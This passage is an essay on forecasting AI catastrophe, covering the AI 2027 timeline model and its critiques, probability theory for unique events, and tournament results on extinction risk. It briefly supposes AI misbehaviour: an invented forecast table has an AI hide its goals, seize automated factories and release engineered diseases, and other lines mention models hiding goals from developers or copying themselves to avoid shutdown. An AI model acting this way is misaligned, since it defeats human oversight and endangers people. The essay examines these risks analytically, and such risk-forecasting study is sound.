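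Many readers got a different impression. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and the coverage focused on the date. When the team published longer timelines in the winter, newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Independent* reported that an expert had pushed back the timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project complained that reporters had compared the old mode with the new median and mistaken Lifland's figures for Kokotajlo's. Comparing a mode of 2027 with a median of late 2030 makes Kokotajlo's revision look about a year larger than it was. But the project admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

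Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, predicted something like this in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He expected people to look back on the scenario and think it had been too fast, because some unlikely event would have slowed things down. He wished this warning had been more visible, instead of "tucked away in a few places".

### The model behind the date

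The website also included a model of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI systems could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the same tasks take people. It gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before.

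In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The curve started with tasks of 15 minutes and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. The doubling times therefore add up to

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

by which time the length of the tasks has doubled infinitely often. The starting length isn't in the formula, so the curve goes to infinity in less than four years whether today's AI can manage 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond ones. A reader called Peter Johnson had made much the same complaint earlier, saying that the model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". AI Futures Project replied that the curve was a quick approximation to recent trends, which wouldn't apply to the sloth.

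The critic also showed that the past data could settle little. He fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the same 11 measurements. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite task length and the other a task length of only a few months. He objected to people presenting a rough model as rigorous research, attaching it to a gripping story and encouraging others to plan their lives around it. He had no objection to rough models or stories about the future in themselves. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by another reader, praised his technical work and repeated his point that a curve the team had shown the public didn't match the one in its simulations. The reader was less impressed by his philosophical conclusions, which the critic seemed to hold with much more confidence.

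Lifland and his co-authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they say that correcting these mistakes and making a few smaller changes of their own moved the simpler model's median date for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They agreed that many curves fit the data, but defended the accelerating curve and thought they should have given it more weight.

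Their main defence was that people can't avoid acting on some view of the future. Someone who goes to law school is betting that there will still be work for lawyers when she graduates, even if she has never thought about AI. They argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They compared their project to the war games armies run to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. The armies don't expect to predict the war, but they hope the games will leave them less surprised by it.

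That is a good reason to write the story, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the year. A model provides little support for any particular date if corrections from two outside readers can move its median by more than two years. Still, a 30% chance would be enough to worry about, so the corrections weakened the case for 2027 more than the case that superhuman AI might come soon.

The model didn't produce the date. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished the timeline model late, when rewriting the story would have been a lot of work, and that the model mainly served to explain their reasoning. Readers could easily have assumed that the story was based on its technical appendix.

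### Attention without liability

An author can call a piece "only a scenario" to get the publicity of a prediction without the risk of being proved wrong. She can put a year in the title, draw a million readers, and, if the events don't happen by then, point to a footnote that says the piece wasn't a prediction.

This criticism is partly true of *AI 2027*. Lifland accepts that the title helped to focus attention on the date, although he says the effect was larger than the team expected. But Alexander's announcement had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and included the team's later medians. People trying to pass off a scenario as a prediction would hardly have published that on the first day. It's fairer to say that the team made the uncertainty clear to careful readers but should have known that most people wouldn't read carefully.

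A conditional forecast can also avoid being proved wrong, because it can't be tested unless its condition is met. If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, nobody will find out whether it would have killed everyone. The same team's latest forecasts have this problem. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which also judges that reality has moved at about 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, gives dates on the condition that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, as many of the people giving warnings want, AGI could arrive decades after those dates without contradicting the forecast. Separating the technical question from the political one makes sense, but a reader who wants to know what will happen also needs the probability that nobody slows AI down.

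A dated prediction can still be hard to assess if it has no stated probability. Anthropic has said it expects extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this to be clearly false by mid-2027, but notes that Anthropic hasn't made clear how likely it thinks the prediction is. Some of the company's statements suggest more than 50%. If it doesn't give a figure and the prediction fails, its defenders will be able to say it only thought this quite likely.

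### How authors can make themselves easier to catch

One remedy is to include events that people can check long before the story ends. In *AI 2027*, AI systems make AI software improve 50% faster in early 2026. In 2027, when the systems have become advanced hackers, only 4% of Americans name AI in Gallup's regular poll about the country's most important problem. By October, after a leak to the press, 20% do. When a critic called the 4% too low, the AI Futures Project defended it by pointing out that climate change had recently scored only 1%.

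Markers like these test a scenario's intermediate steps more than its outcome. If Gallup's figure turns out to be exactly 4%, that will show an understanding of American opinion, but not that a superintelligence would kill anyone. The most useful markers are events that would be surprising unless the dangerous part of the scenario were true.

Authors can also bet on their forecasts. Kokotajlo's team bet Diego Basch $100 at even odds that there would be a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. In a second bet, with Jan Kulveit, the team wins $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate by April 2028 as Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and loses $100 if it doesn't. Those odds are worth accepting if the team thinks it has more than a one in nine chance of winning, so a loss would do little to discredit it. The team also noticed that most of the bets it was offered depended on whether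 AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028, and asked for conditional bets on what would happen if it did.

A conditional forecast can't be tested if its condition is never met. A forecaster can reduce this problem by stating both what she expects if a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2028 and what she expects if it doesn't. One of the two conditions must hold, so one of her forecasts will always apply. Forecasting shorter steps also helps. For example, "If a company automates most of its coding, its research will go at least twice as fast within a year" could be tested much sooner than a claim about superintelligence.

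Putting probabilities beside the story is the most direct remedy, and *AI 2027* had a panel of figures that changed as readers scrolled. Its weakness is that the same people chose the story and the numbers. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the two jobs to different people. It starts from a practice in American terrorism insurance. The government required insurers to estimate what they would have had to pay if a car bomb had exploded on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. In the scenario, the bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which the wind carried about ten kilometres to the north-east.

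Under the proposal, one group would write equally detailed stories about AI catastrophes. A separate group of underwriters, the people who set insurance terms, would estimate each catastrophe's likelihood and damage. An agency would publish each story with its estimates, and the process would repeat with another story. In the simplest version of the math, the expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from each. For example, a hypothetical $100 billion disaster that happens once in 200 years costs an average of $500 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues think the stories have to come first, because underwriters can't estimate the damage from an event until someone has imagined it.

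This would stop authors from choosing odds that favor their own scenarios. It would also show readers when a frightening scenario was very unlikely, and Carpenter and colleagues hope it would restrain pessimism as well as complacency. But in the Atlanta exercise, the government asked insurers only what the bomb would cost, not how likely it was. Insurers know a lot about the cost of contaminated buildings, but there is no obvious reason to think they know how likely AI systems are to seize power.

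The detail is also a problem, because the chance of that bomb on that corner at that hour was practically zero. An underwriter would have to estimate the chance of a family of similar attacks and decide which details mattered. Carpenter and colleagues raise this question but don't settle it, and so far they have offered a design and a mathematical model but no results.

### Rewriting the warning

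Coxon's "could kill us all by the end of the decade" has an event and a rough date. The table below shows a possible fuller version. **All the numbers are invented** and are not an estimate of the risk.

| Part | Rewritten warning |
|---|---|
| Event | Fewer than 5,000 people are alive, because an AI system did something that the people running it did not intend |
| Date | By 31 December 2030 |
| Condition | By 31 December 2028, a company has an AI system that does every part of AI research better than its best human researchers (25%) |
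| Probability | 8% if the condition holds and 0.2% if it doesn't, so about 2% overall |
| Mechanism | The system hides its goals, gains control of automated laboratories and factories, and releases several engineered diseases once it can manage without people. This route accounts for about a quarter of the 2% |
| Marker for 2027 | By the end of the year, AI systems choose and run most research projects at a leading company without a person approving each one (35%) |
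| Marker for 2028 | By the end of June, outside investigators find that a model in public use had hidden a goal from its developer for at least three months (15%) |
| Marker for 2029 | By the end of the year, factories with no human workers produce most of the parts for more such factories (5%) |

The formula above gives an overall figure of 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 0.2% = 2.15%. The threshold of 5,000 survivors, which forecasters have used in tournaments, means that people would still be alive to judge whether the forecast came true. The mechanism covers only part of the total because, as with any scenario, the actual route will probably be different.

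A sceptic can say which part of the forecast he rejects. Somebody who thinks that AI research will stall can lower the 25% and leave the other numbers unchanged. Marcus, who wanted to know how a hostile AI would kill everyone, can dispute the 8% by showing that the diseases wouldn't reach everybody and that the other routes are no better. The forecaster has also committed to revising her forecast at the start of 2029, when her probability for the following two years will become roughly 8% if the condition has been met and 0.2% if it hasn't.

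Far fewer people would read the table than read Coxon's thread, but he could have posted the short sentence with a link to the long version. He would then have had to explain where his numbers came from, which is much harder than filling in a table.

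## Probabilities for an event without precedent

Hubinger's "more than 10%" was a bolder claim than Coxon's "could", but anyone can attach a percentage to an event, so the figure doesn't mean he knew more. Ball suspected that it had no basis. To judge whether Ball was right, it helps to know what a probability describes when the event has never happened.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

If an urn contains 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the probability of drawing a white ball is 40%. You can check this by drawing a ball a few hundred times, putting it back each time, and counting the white ones. On one view, a probability is this kind of long-run frequency. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defended the view in the 1920s, concluded that a single event, such as one particular person's death, has no meaningful probability. By his standard, Hubinger's 10% is meaningless because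 humanity can go extinct only once. A surgeon also couldn't tell a patient her own chance of surviving an operation.

Most forecasters use the word "probability" differently, to mean a degree of belief, or how strongly somebody expects an event given what she knows. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a few years later, showed that a person cannot reasonably assign these degrees of belief however she likes.

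One requirement is that her probabilities be consistent with each other. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that a major government will block the release of an AI model by 2030, and a 50% chance that none will. She should then be willing to pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if one does, and $50 for a ticket worth $100 if none does. If she buys both, she will spend $110 and get back $100, whatever governments do.

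Inconsistencies between probability estimates can be hard to notice. In 2024 Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, imagined a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at about one in a million. He also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day, and he would raise his estimate for extinction to one in a thousand if that happened. These estimates are inconsistent because they put the chance of such an attack followed by extinction at 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his figure for extinction by any route.

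A person should also be ready to bet at the odds she states. If she gives an event a 10% chance, she should be equally happy with a prize if it happens or the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 10 of the 100 balls are red. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody could collect the prize. A bet on survival doesn't reveal her odds either. Given a choice between a prize in 2036 if humanity still exists and the same prize in 2036 if she draws a ball that isn't red, she should choose the first even if she thinks extinction is nearly certain, because it pays in every future in which she can spend the money.

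Someone who is almost sure that pigeons will conquer the earth can still have coherent beliefs and be willing to bet on them. Calibration is a stricter test because it compares probabilities with what happens. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander gives the example of Samotsvety, a competition-winning forecasting team. Events to which the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, so an oil trader would do better to use its estimate of the chance that a president will be impeached than to make one up. Alexander sees no reason not to call a number the chance of an impeachment if it behaves like one in every way. He offers the word "shmrobability" to anyone who still objects, and puts his own shmrobability of AI destroying all humans before 2100 at 20%.

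The argument is convincing for impeachments. But the forecasting group Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions whose outcomes became known, and critics doubt that this skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest version of the critics' case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They ask readers to imagine that the two of them had announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take this seriously without asking for evidence, but they argue that people take percentages about AI seriously because most of the percentages we meet come from a sound method.

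They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: from past cases, from a theory or from judgement.

Insurers estimate how likely a driver is to crash by counting past crashes among similar drivers, who form the reference class. There is never one correct reference class, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Choosing one is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave us the word "superforecaster", has pointed out that no country had ever left the euro when people were forecasting whether Greece would. Forecasters could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

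Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but think extinction from AI is far more unusual than anything on Tetlock's list. People have tried using the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

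A good theory can make up for missing cases. The critics cite asteroid impacts as a risk for which scientists have both a good theory and past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Suppose, in round numbers, that an impact as powerful as a small atomic bomb happens once a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts eight times rarer. An impact a million times as powerful should then happen about once every 260,000 years (8⁶), although nobody has ever seen one. Physicists can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world.

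There is nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain uses, and assuming a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much shakier than the asteroid ones. Even if both assumptions are right, they don't help anyone estimate the risk of losing control of AI.

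The only remaining basis for these probabilities is judgement, and critics call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". People also react differently to the same number. When Lina Khan chaired America's Federal Trade Commission, she bewildered the experts by describing herself as an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%.

The argument gives us good reason not to care much about the difference between a forecast of 5% and one of 10%. It doesn't show that the forecaster knows nothing, because judgement can combine several past cases and bits of theory that are each too weak to produce a number alone. A forecaster who does this should be able to say what he combined. Hubinger didn't say in his posts, so in his case the critics' description is hard to dispute.

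### The forecasters' replies

Hickman replied that people regularly forecast events without a clear reference class. In mid-December 2021, the average forecast on Metaculus was a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This example is good evidence for forecasting in general but weaker evidence for forecasts about AI, because countries have invaded their neighbours many times.

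The choice of reference class causes trouble even for ordinary risks. Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that a natural pandemic would kill very roughly a million people within ten years. It counted four such pandemics in the previous hundred years, which gives 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%. The Spanish flu of 1918 fell just outside that period, and extending it to 107 years to include the flu would raise the figure to about 38%. Samotsvety's six forecasters started from the historical record and adjusted by judgement, giving probabilities between 10% and 30%, with an average of 22%, and few people would call the result worthless.

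Alexander wants to treat AI the same way. Most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability. But AI is more likely to do so than a new method of cracking walnuts, so we shouldn't treat it as a typical technology. He argues that a number from 0 to 100 expresses whatever we conclude more clearly than "a little likely, but not super likely".

He goes too far when he says that someone with no knowledge at all should give a 50% chance that AI can destroy the world. That person could just as well list three outcomes (AI kills everybody, some people or nobody) and give each of them a third, so complete ignorance doesn't justify any particular number. But anyone who understands the question knows at least something relevant to it.

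Another reply is that people who decline to give a number still use one without stating it. A government that rejects an expensive precaution acts as if the danger were too unlikely to justify the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a comparison between two probabilities. They also say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times what they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which puts their limit for optimism at around 0.015%. That is a surprisingly specific number from people who think such numbers have no basis, though it isn't an estimate of the risk.

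In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani argues that decisions don't need probabilities. Instead, people can think of several options, criticise each as thoroughly as the decision deserves, and choose the one that survives best. This is a sensible way to compare options, but an obvious criticism of many precautions is that they cost too much given how unlikely the disaster is, and nobody can judge that criticism without some idea of the disaster's probability.

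The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept Alexander's view that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. They object to governments basing policy on forecasts of extinction, because the forecasts are so unreliable, though they admit that this could in theory change. They have no objection to such forecasts as academic work, and they would like more forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects.

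Forecasters make concessions too. Alexander says that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars landings. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to the subject because forecasters wait so long to find out whether they were right, though Karger and Tetlock later helped to run one.

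### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, the 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for reasons that helped other people forecast better.

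The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they rewarded long-range forecasts by a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted the other participants' forecasts, and those who came closest scored best.

The table shows the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes more than 10% of people to die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
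| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Individuals differed even more than the groups did. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave figures too close to zero to see on the tournament's graph.

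Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people, even among the most active participants, changed their minds during four months of discussion, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been patiently weighing the evidence. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that they were right, on questions where a wrong answer could not embarrass them for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

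Several participants who commented on the institute's announcement had more mundane explanations. One said that feedback took so long he had forgotten his reasoning by the time it arrived, and that most people's notes seemed hastily written. Another said he had often changed his mind in conversation, but perhaps never in an online comment thread.

The comments also raise doubts about who took part. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. And 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who finished may therefore have been more worried than AI experts in general.

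The result that casts the most doubt on these numbers comes from a separate survey of the public. People who estimated the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in…") gave answers about a million times lower than people who used percentages. One of the institute's employees said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That seems right, but as another commenter replied, a much smaller effect could still change an estimate a thousandfold.

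### Why the two groups disagree

Different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive explain only a little of the disagreement between the groups. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. According to the institute and Hadshar, the superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

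In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues investigated the remaining disagreement for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to read, forecast and argue for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant 31. Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes outcomes other than extinction. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

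Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed. They also had broadly similar expectations for the years up to 2030. The participants looked for questions whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

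Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group). But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Each side thought the other had picked the wrong reference class. Tetlock is right that forecasters can always find a reference class, but here much of the answer depends on which one they choose, and eight weeks of argument didn't settle that choice.

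The study also shows that a probability of doom combines a judgment of how dangerous AI is with a prediction of how people will respond. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public were giving the risk more attention after the release of GPT-4. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that an astronomer can estimate the danger from asteroids while ignoring what people might do about them, but AI wouldn't exist without people, and its makers try to keep it under control as part of making a useful product. So a forecaster who gives a low number may think that AI isn't very dangerous, or that it is dangerous enough for people to be careful.

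### The figures from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a standing panel of experts, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause more than 10% of the world's population to die within a five-year period, under two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%.

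These estimates don't show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022, when AI experts gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. The participants are different, and the older estimate wasn't conditional on how fast AI would progress. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, so the 10% is not an estimate of extinction risk.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters evidently don't consider every AI disaster unlikely. They disagree with the worried experts about disasters that would kill nearly everyone. Members of the public gave only 35% for the smaller disaster, which is another reason not to read the worry in the September polls as a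 probability.

### Does disagreement mean that nobody knows?

Narayanan and Kapoor see forecasts that differ a hundredfold as a sign that people are guessing. They have a point, because people who give estimates of 0.1% and 12% after discussing the same arguments for four months can't all have weighed those arguments well.

But if one surgeon says that an operation has a 1% chance of killing you and another says 10%, that is a reason to question their methods, not to conclude that the operation is safe. The tournament's groups also agreed about more than their medians suggest. Even the superforecasters thought that AI was nearly ninety times as likely to cause extinction by 2100 as causes that don't involve people (0.38% against 0.0043%). When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. One of the sceptics in the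 follow-up study said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Disagreement among experts doesn't by itself justify a low estimate either, or the conclusion that the danger is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor give separate reasons to think the estimates are too high, including that the field attracts people who already believe in the danger, which is the point behind Guerrero-Saade's remark about recruitment.

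The disagreement does rule out a precise average. In the follow-up study, the groups ended at 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average of these is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which many forecasters prefer, is about 1.5%. The choice of formula therefore changes the estimated risk from AI by a factor of six or seven. The choice hardly matters when forecasters roughly agree, as with Samotsvety's six pandemic forecasts, for which the same two methods give 23% and 22%.

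### Probability and confidence

President Obama faced a similar problem in the spring of 2011, when he had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that others gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%, and that Obama found the discussion confusing.

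Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, and Richard Zeckhauser, an economist, think such discussions go wrong because people confuse the probability of a claim with their confidence in that probability. Somebody who says a candidate has a 50% chance of winning may have studied excellent polls that show a tie, or may never have heard of either candidate. Alexander observes the same thing about coins, but he thinks anybody who cares how much a forecaster knows can ask. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser want forecasters to volunteer this information, and they divide confidence into three parts.

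A probability doesn't show how reliable the evidence behind it is. In 2007 American analysts were virtually sure that a reactor in the Syrian desert was part of a weapons programme. But they couldn't find the rest of the programme, so the director of the CIA told President Bush that he had low confidence in the conclusion. Bush had said he would attack only if a threat was imminent, and he decided not to bomb the reactor.

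**How far reasonable people disagree.** Obama asked why some estimates that bin Laden was in the compound were as high as 95% while others were 60%. Morell said that the bin Laden team had had recent successes, while he remembered how wrong the CIA had been about Iraq's weapons. Obama learned more from that explanation than he could have from an average of the estimates.

Whether to act or wait depends partly on how much the estimate is likely to change. In the autumn of 2010, Obama told officials to look for more evidence about whether bin Laden was living in the compound. By the spring they had run out of ways to get more, and bin Laden might leave at any time. The evidence was still circumstantial and the advisers still disagreed, but they had little left to gain by waiting.

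Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and conclude that forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on the first two parts, which seems right. They leave out the third, where the picture is mixed. People can learn a lot from the next few years and still disagree. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried person whose estimate is 25%. It would fall to about 6% if a certain event happened by 2030, which she thinks has a 20% chance, and rise to about 30% if it didn't. A sceptic who starts at 1% might move to 3.4% or 0.4%, depending on whether a different event happened.

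Confidence in a probability may not matter for a choice that somebody has to make today. A person who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19% should put it at 10%, and in standard decision theory she should act like somebody who knows it is 10%. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that anyone can reduce a range to a single figure in this way. But if she can wait, and a year's research would show which of the two numbers is right, she has a reason to fund it, while the person who already knows the risk is 10% would learn nothing from it.

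A forecaster can report all this in two or three sentences. The worried person in that example could say she puts the risk at 25%, that other informed people put it anywhere from 0.1% upwards, and that her figure rests mainly on judgement. She could then name the event that would lower it to 6%. This is better than giving only the 25% or only a range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the institute's panel of 339 experts, found that about half of the total variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a median alone leaves out a lot. But a range of 0.1% to 25% without a central figure is only slightly more informative than "could".

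## Checking forecasters against results

If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, you can look up how often it rained on the other days she said 70%. Nobody can do that for human extinction, so the next best thing is to look at a forecaster's record on questions that have already been answered and ask how well it predicts their accuracy on questions that are still open.

### Two scoring rules

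Checking whether it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain is a test of calibration. A forecaster can pass it without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 40% of days, someone who forecasts a 40% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability against what happened. The usual rules reward calibration, but they also reward a forecaster for moving away from the average when she has good reason to. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The logarithmic score, written as a penalty, is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores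 about 0.36. Under both rules, a lower score is better and 0 is perfect.

Suppose Anna and Ben answer the same five questions. The questions, forecasts and outcomes are all invented.

| Event | Happened? | Anna | Ben | Brier: Anna | Brier: Ben | Log: Anna | Log: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company releases a new model by June | Yes | 95% | 70% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| A chip factory opens on time | Yes | 90% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
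| A chief executive resigns | No | 5% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| A model wins a mathematics prize | Yes | 90% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| An AI agent breaks into a bank's computers | Yes | 2% | 20% | 0.96 | 0.64 | 3.91 | 1.61 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.20** | **0.22** | **0.85** | **0.65** |

Anna wins on the Brier score and Ben wins on the logarithmic score. Anna was bolder and usually right, but she gave only a 2% chance to the break-in, which happened. The Brier penalty for a single mistake is at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. Five questions are far too few to show who is better. If the break-in hadn't happened, Anna would have won easily under both rules.

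Under either rule, a forecaster expects her best score if she states what she believes. If she thinks an event has a 30% chance and says so, she expects a Brier score of 0.21. If she says 10% to sound reassuring, she expects a worse score of 0.25.

### Can a record expose someone who exaggerates small risks?

In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring forecasters is unreliable for rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. The first may have the better record because she is slightly more accurate about everyday events, even if she overestimates rare ones by a factor of thousands. They say no scoring rule penalises such errors adequately, and they support the claim with a thought experiment.

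Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is 0.1%, so F is the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor say the two would have to answer about a hundred million questions before there was a 95% chance that F had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. If they are right, nobody could ever collect enough answers to tell F and G apart by their scores.

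These figures assume that F and G forecast different events. They disagree on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly, so F's average advantage on the logarithmic score is about 0.000025. Luck affects their scores far more. Even a perfect forecaster scores badly on a question whose true probability is 50%, and F may get more of those than G. Comparing them this way is like testing whether one bathroom scale reads ten grams heavier than another by weighing a different crowd on each. Weighing the same people on both scales would make their weights cancel out.

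Tournaments normally put the same questions to everyone. F and G then get identical scores on the 99% of questions where they agree, and only the rest matter. The calculation that follows is not Narayanan and Kapoor's. Let *e* be 0.01. On questions with a true probability below *e*, F's logarithmic score is better than G's by about *e*/4 on average, and the variance of the difference is also about *e*/4. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when his expected lead is 1.645 times its standard error, which requires

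N ≈ 1.645² × (e/4) ÷ (e/4)² = 1.645² × 4/e ≈ 1,080

So about 1,000 questions with true probabilities under 1% are enough, or about 100,000 ordinary ones. With the Brier score, the same method gives 1.645² × 3/*e*, or about 800 rare questions. The method assumes that F's total lead follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true because about five of the 1,000 events would happen. The number of questions needed is therefore probably somewhat higher, but a hundred million is still too high by a factor of about a thousand.

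G also exaggerates only slightly, since the events he rounds up to 1% have an average probability of 0.5%. The critics worry about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, and she is much easier to catch. If she does this on 300 unrelated questions, almost certainly none of the events will happen. If each event really had a 1% chance, the probability of none happening would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

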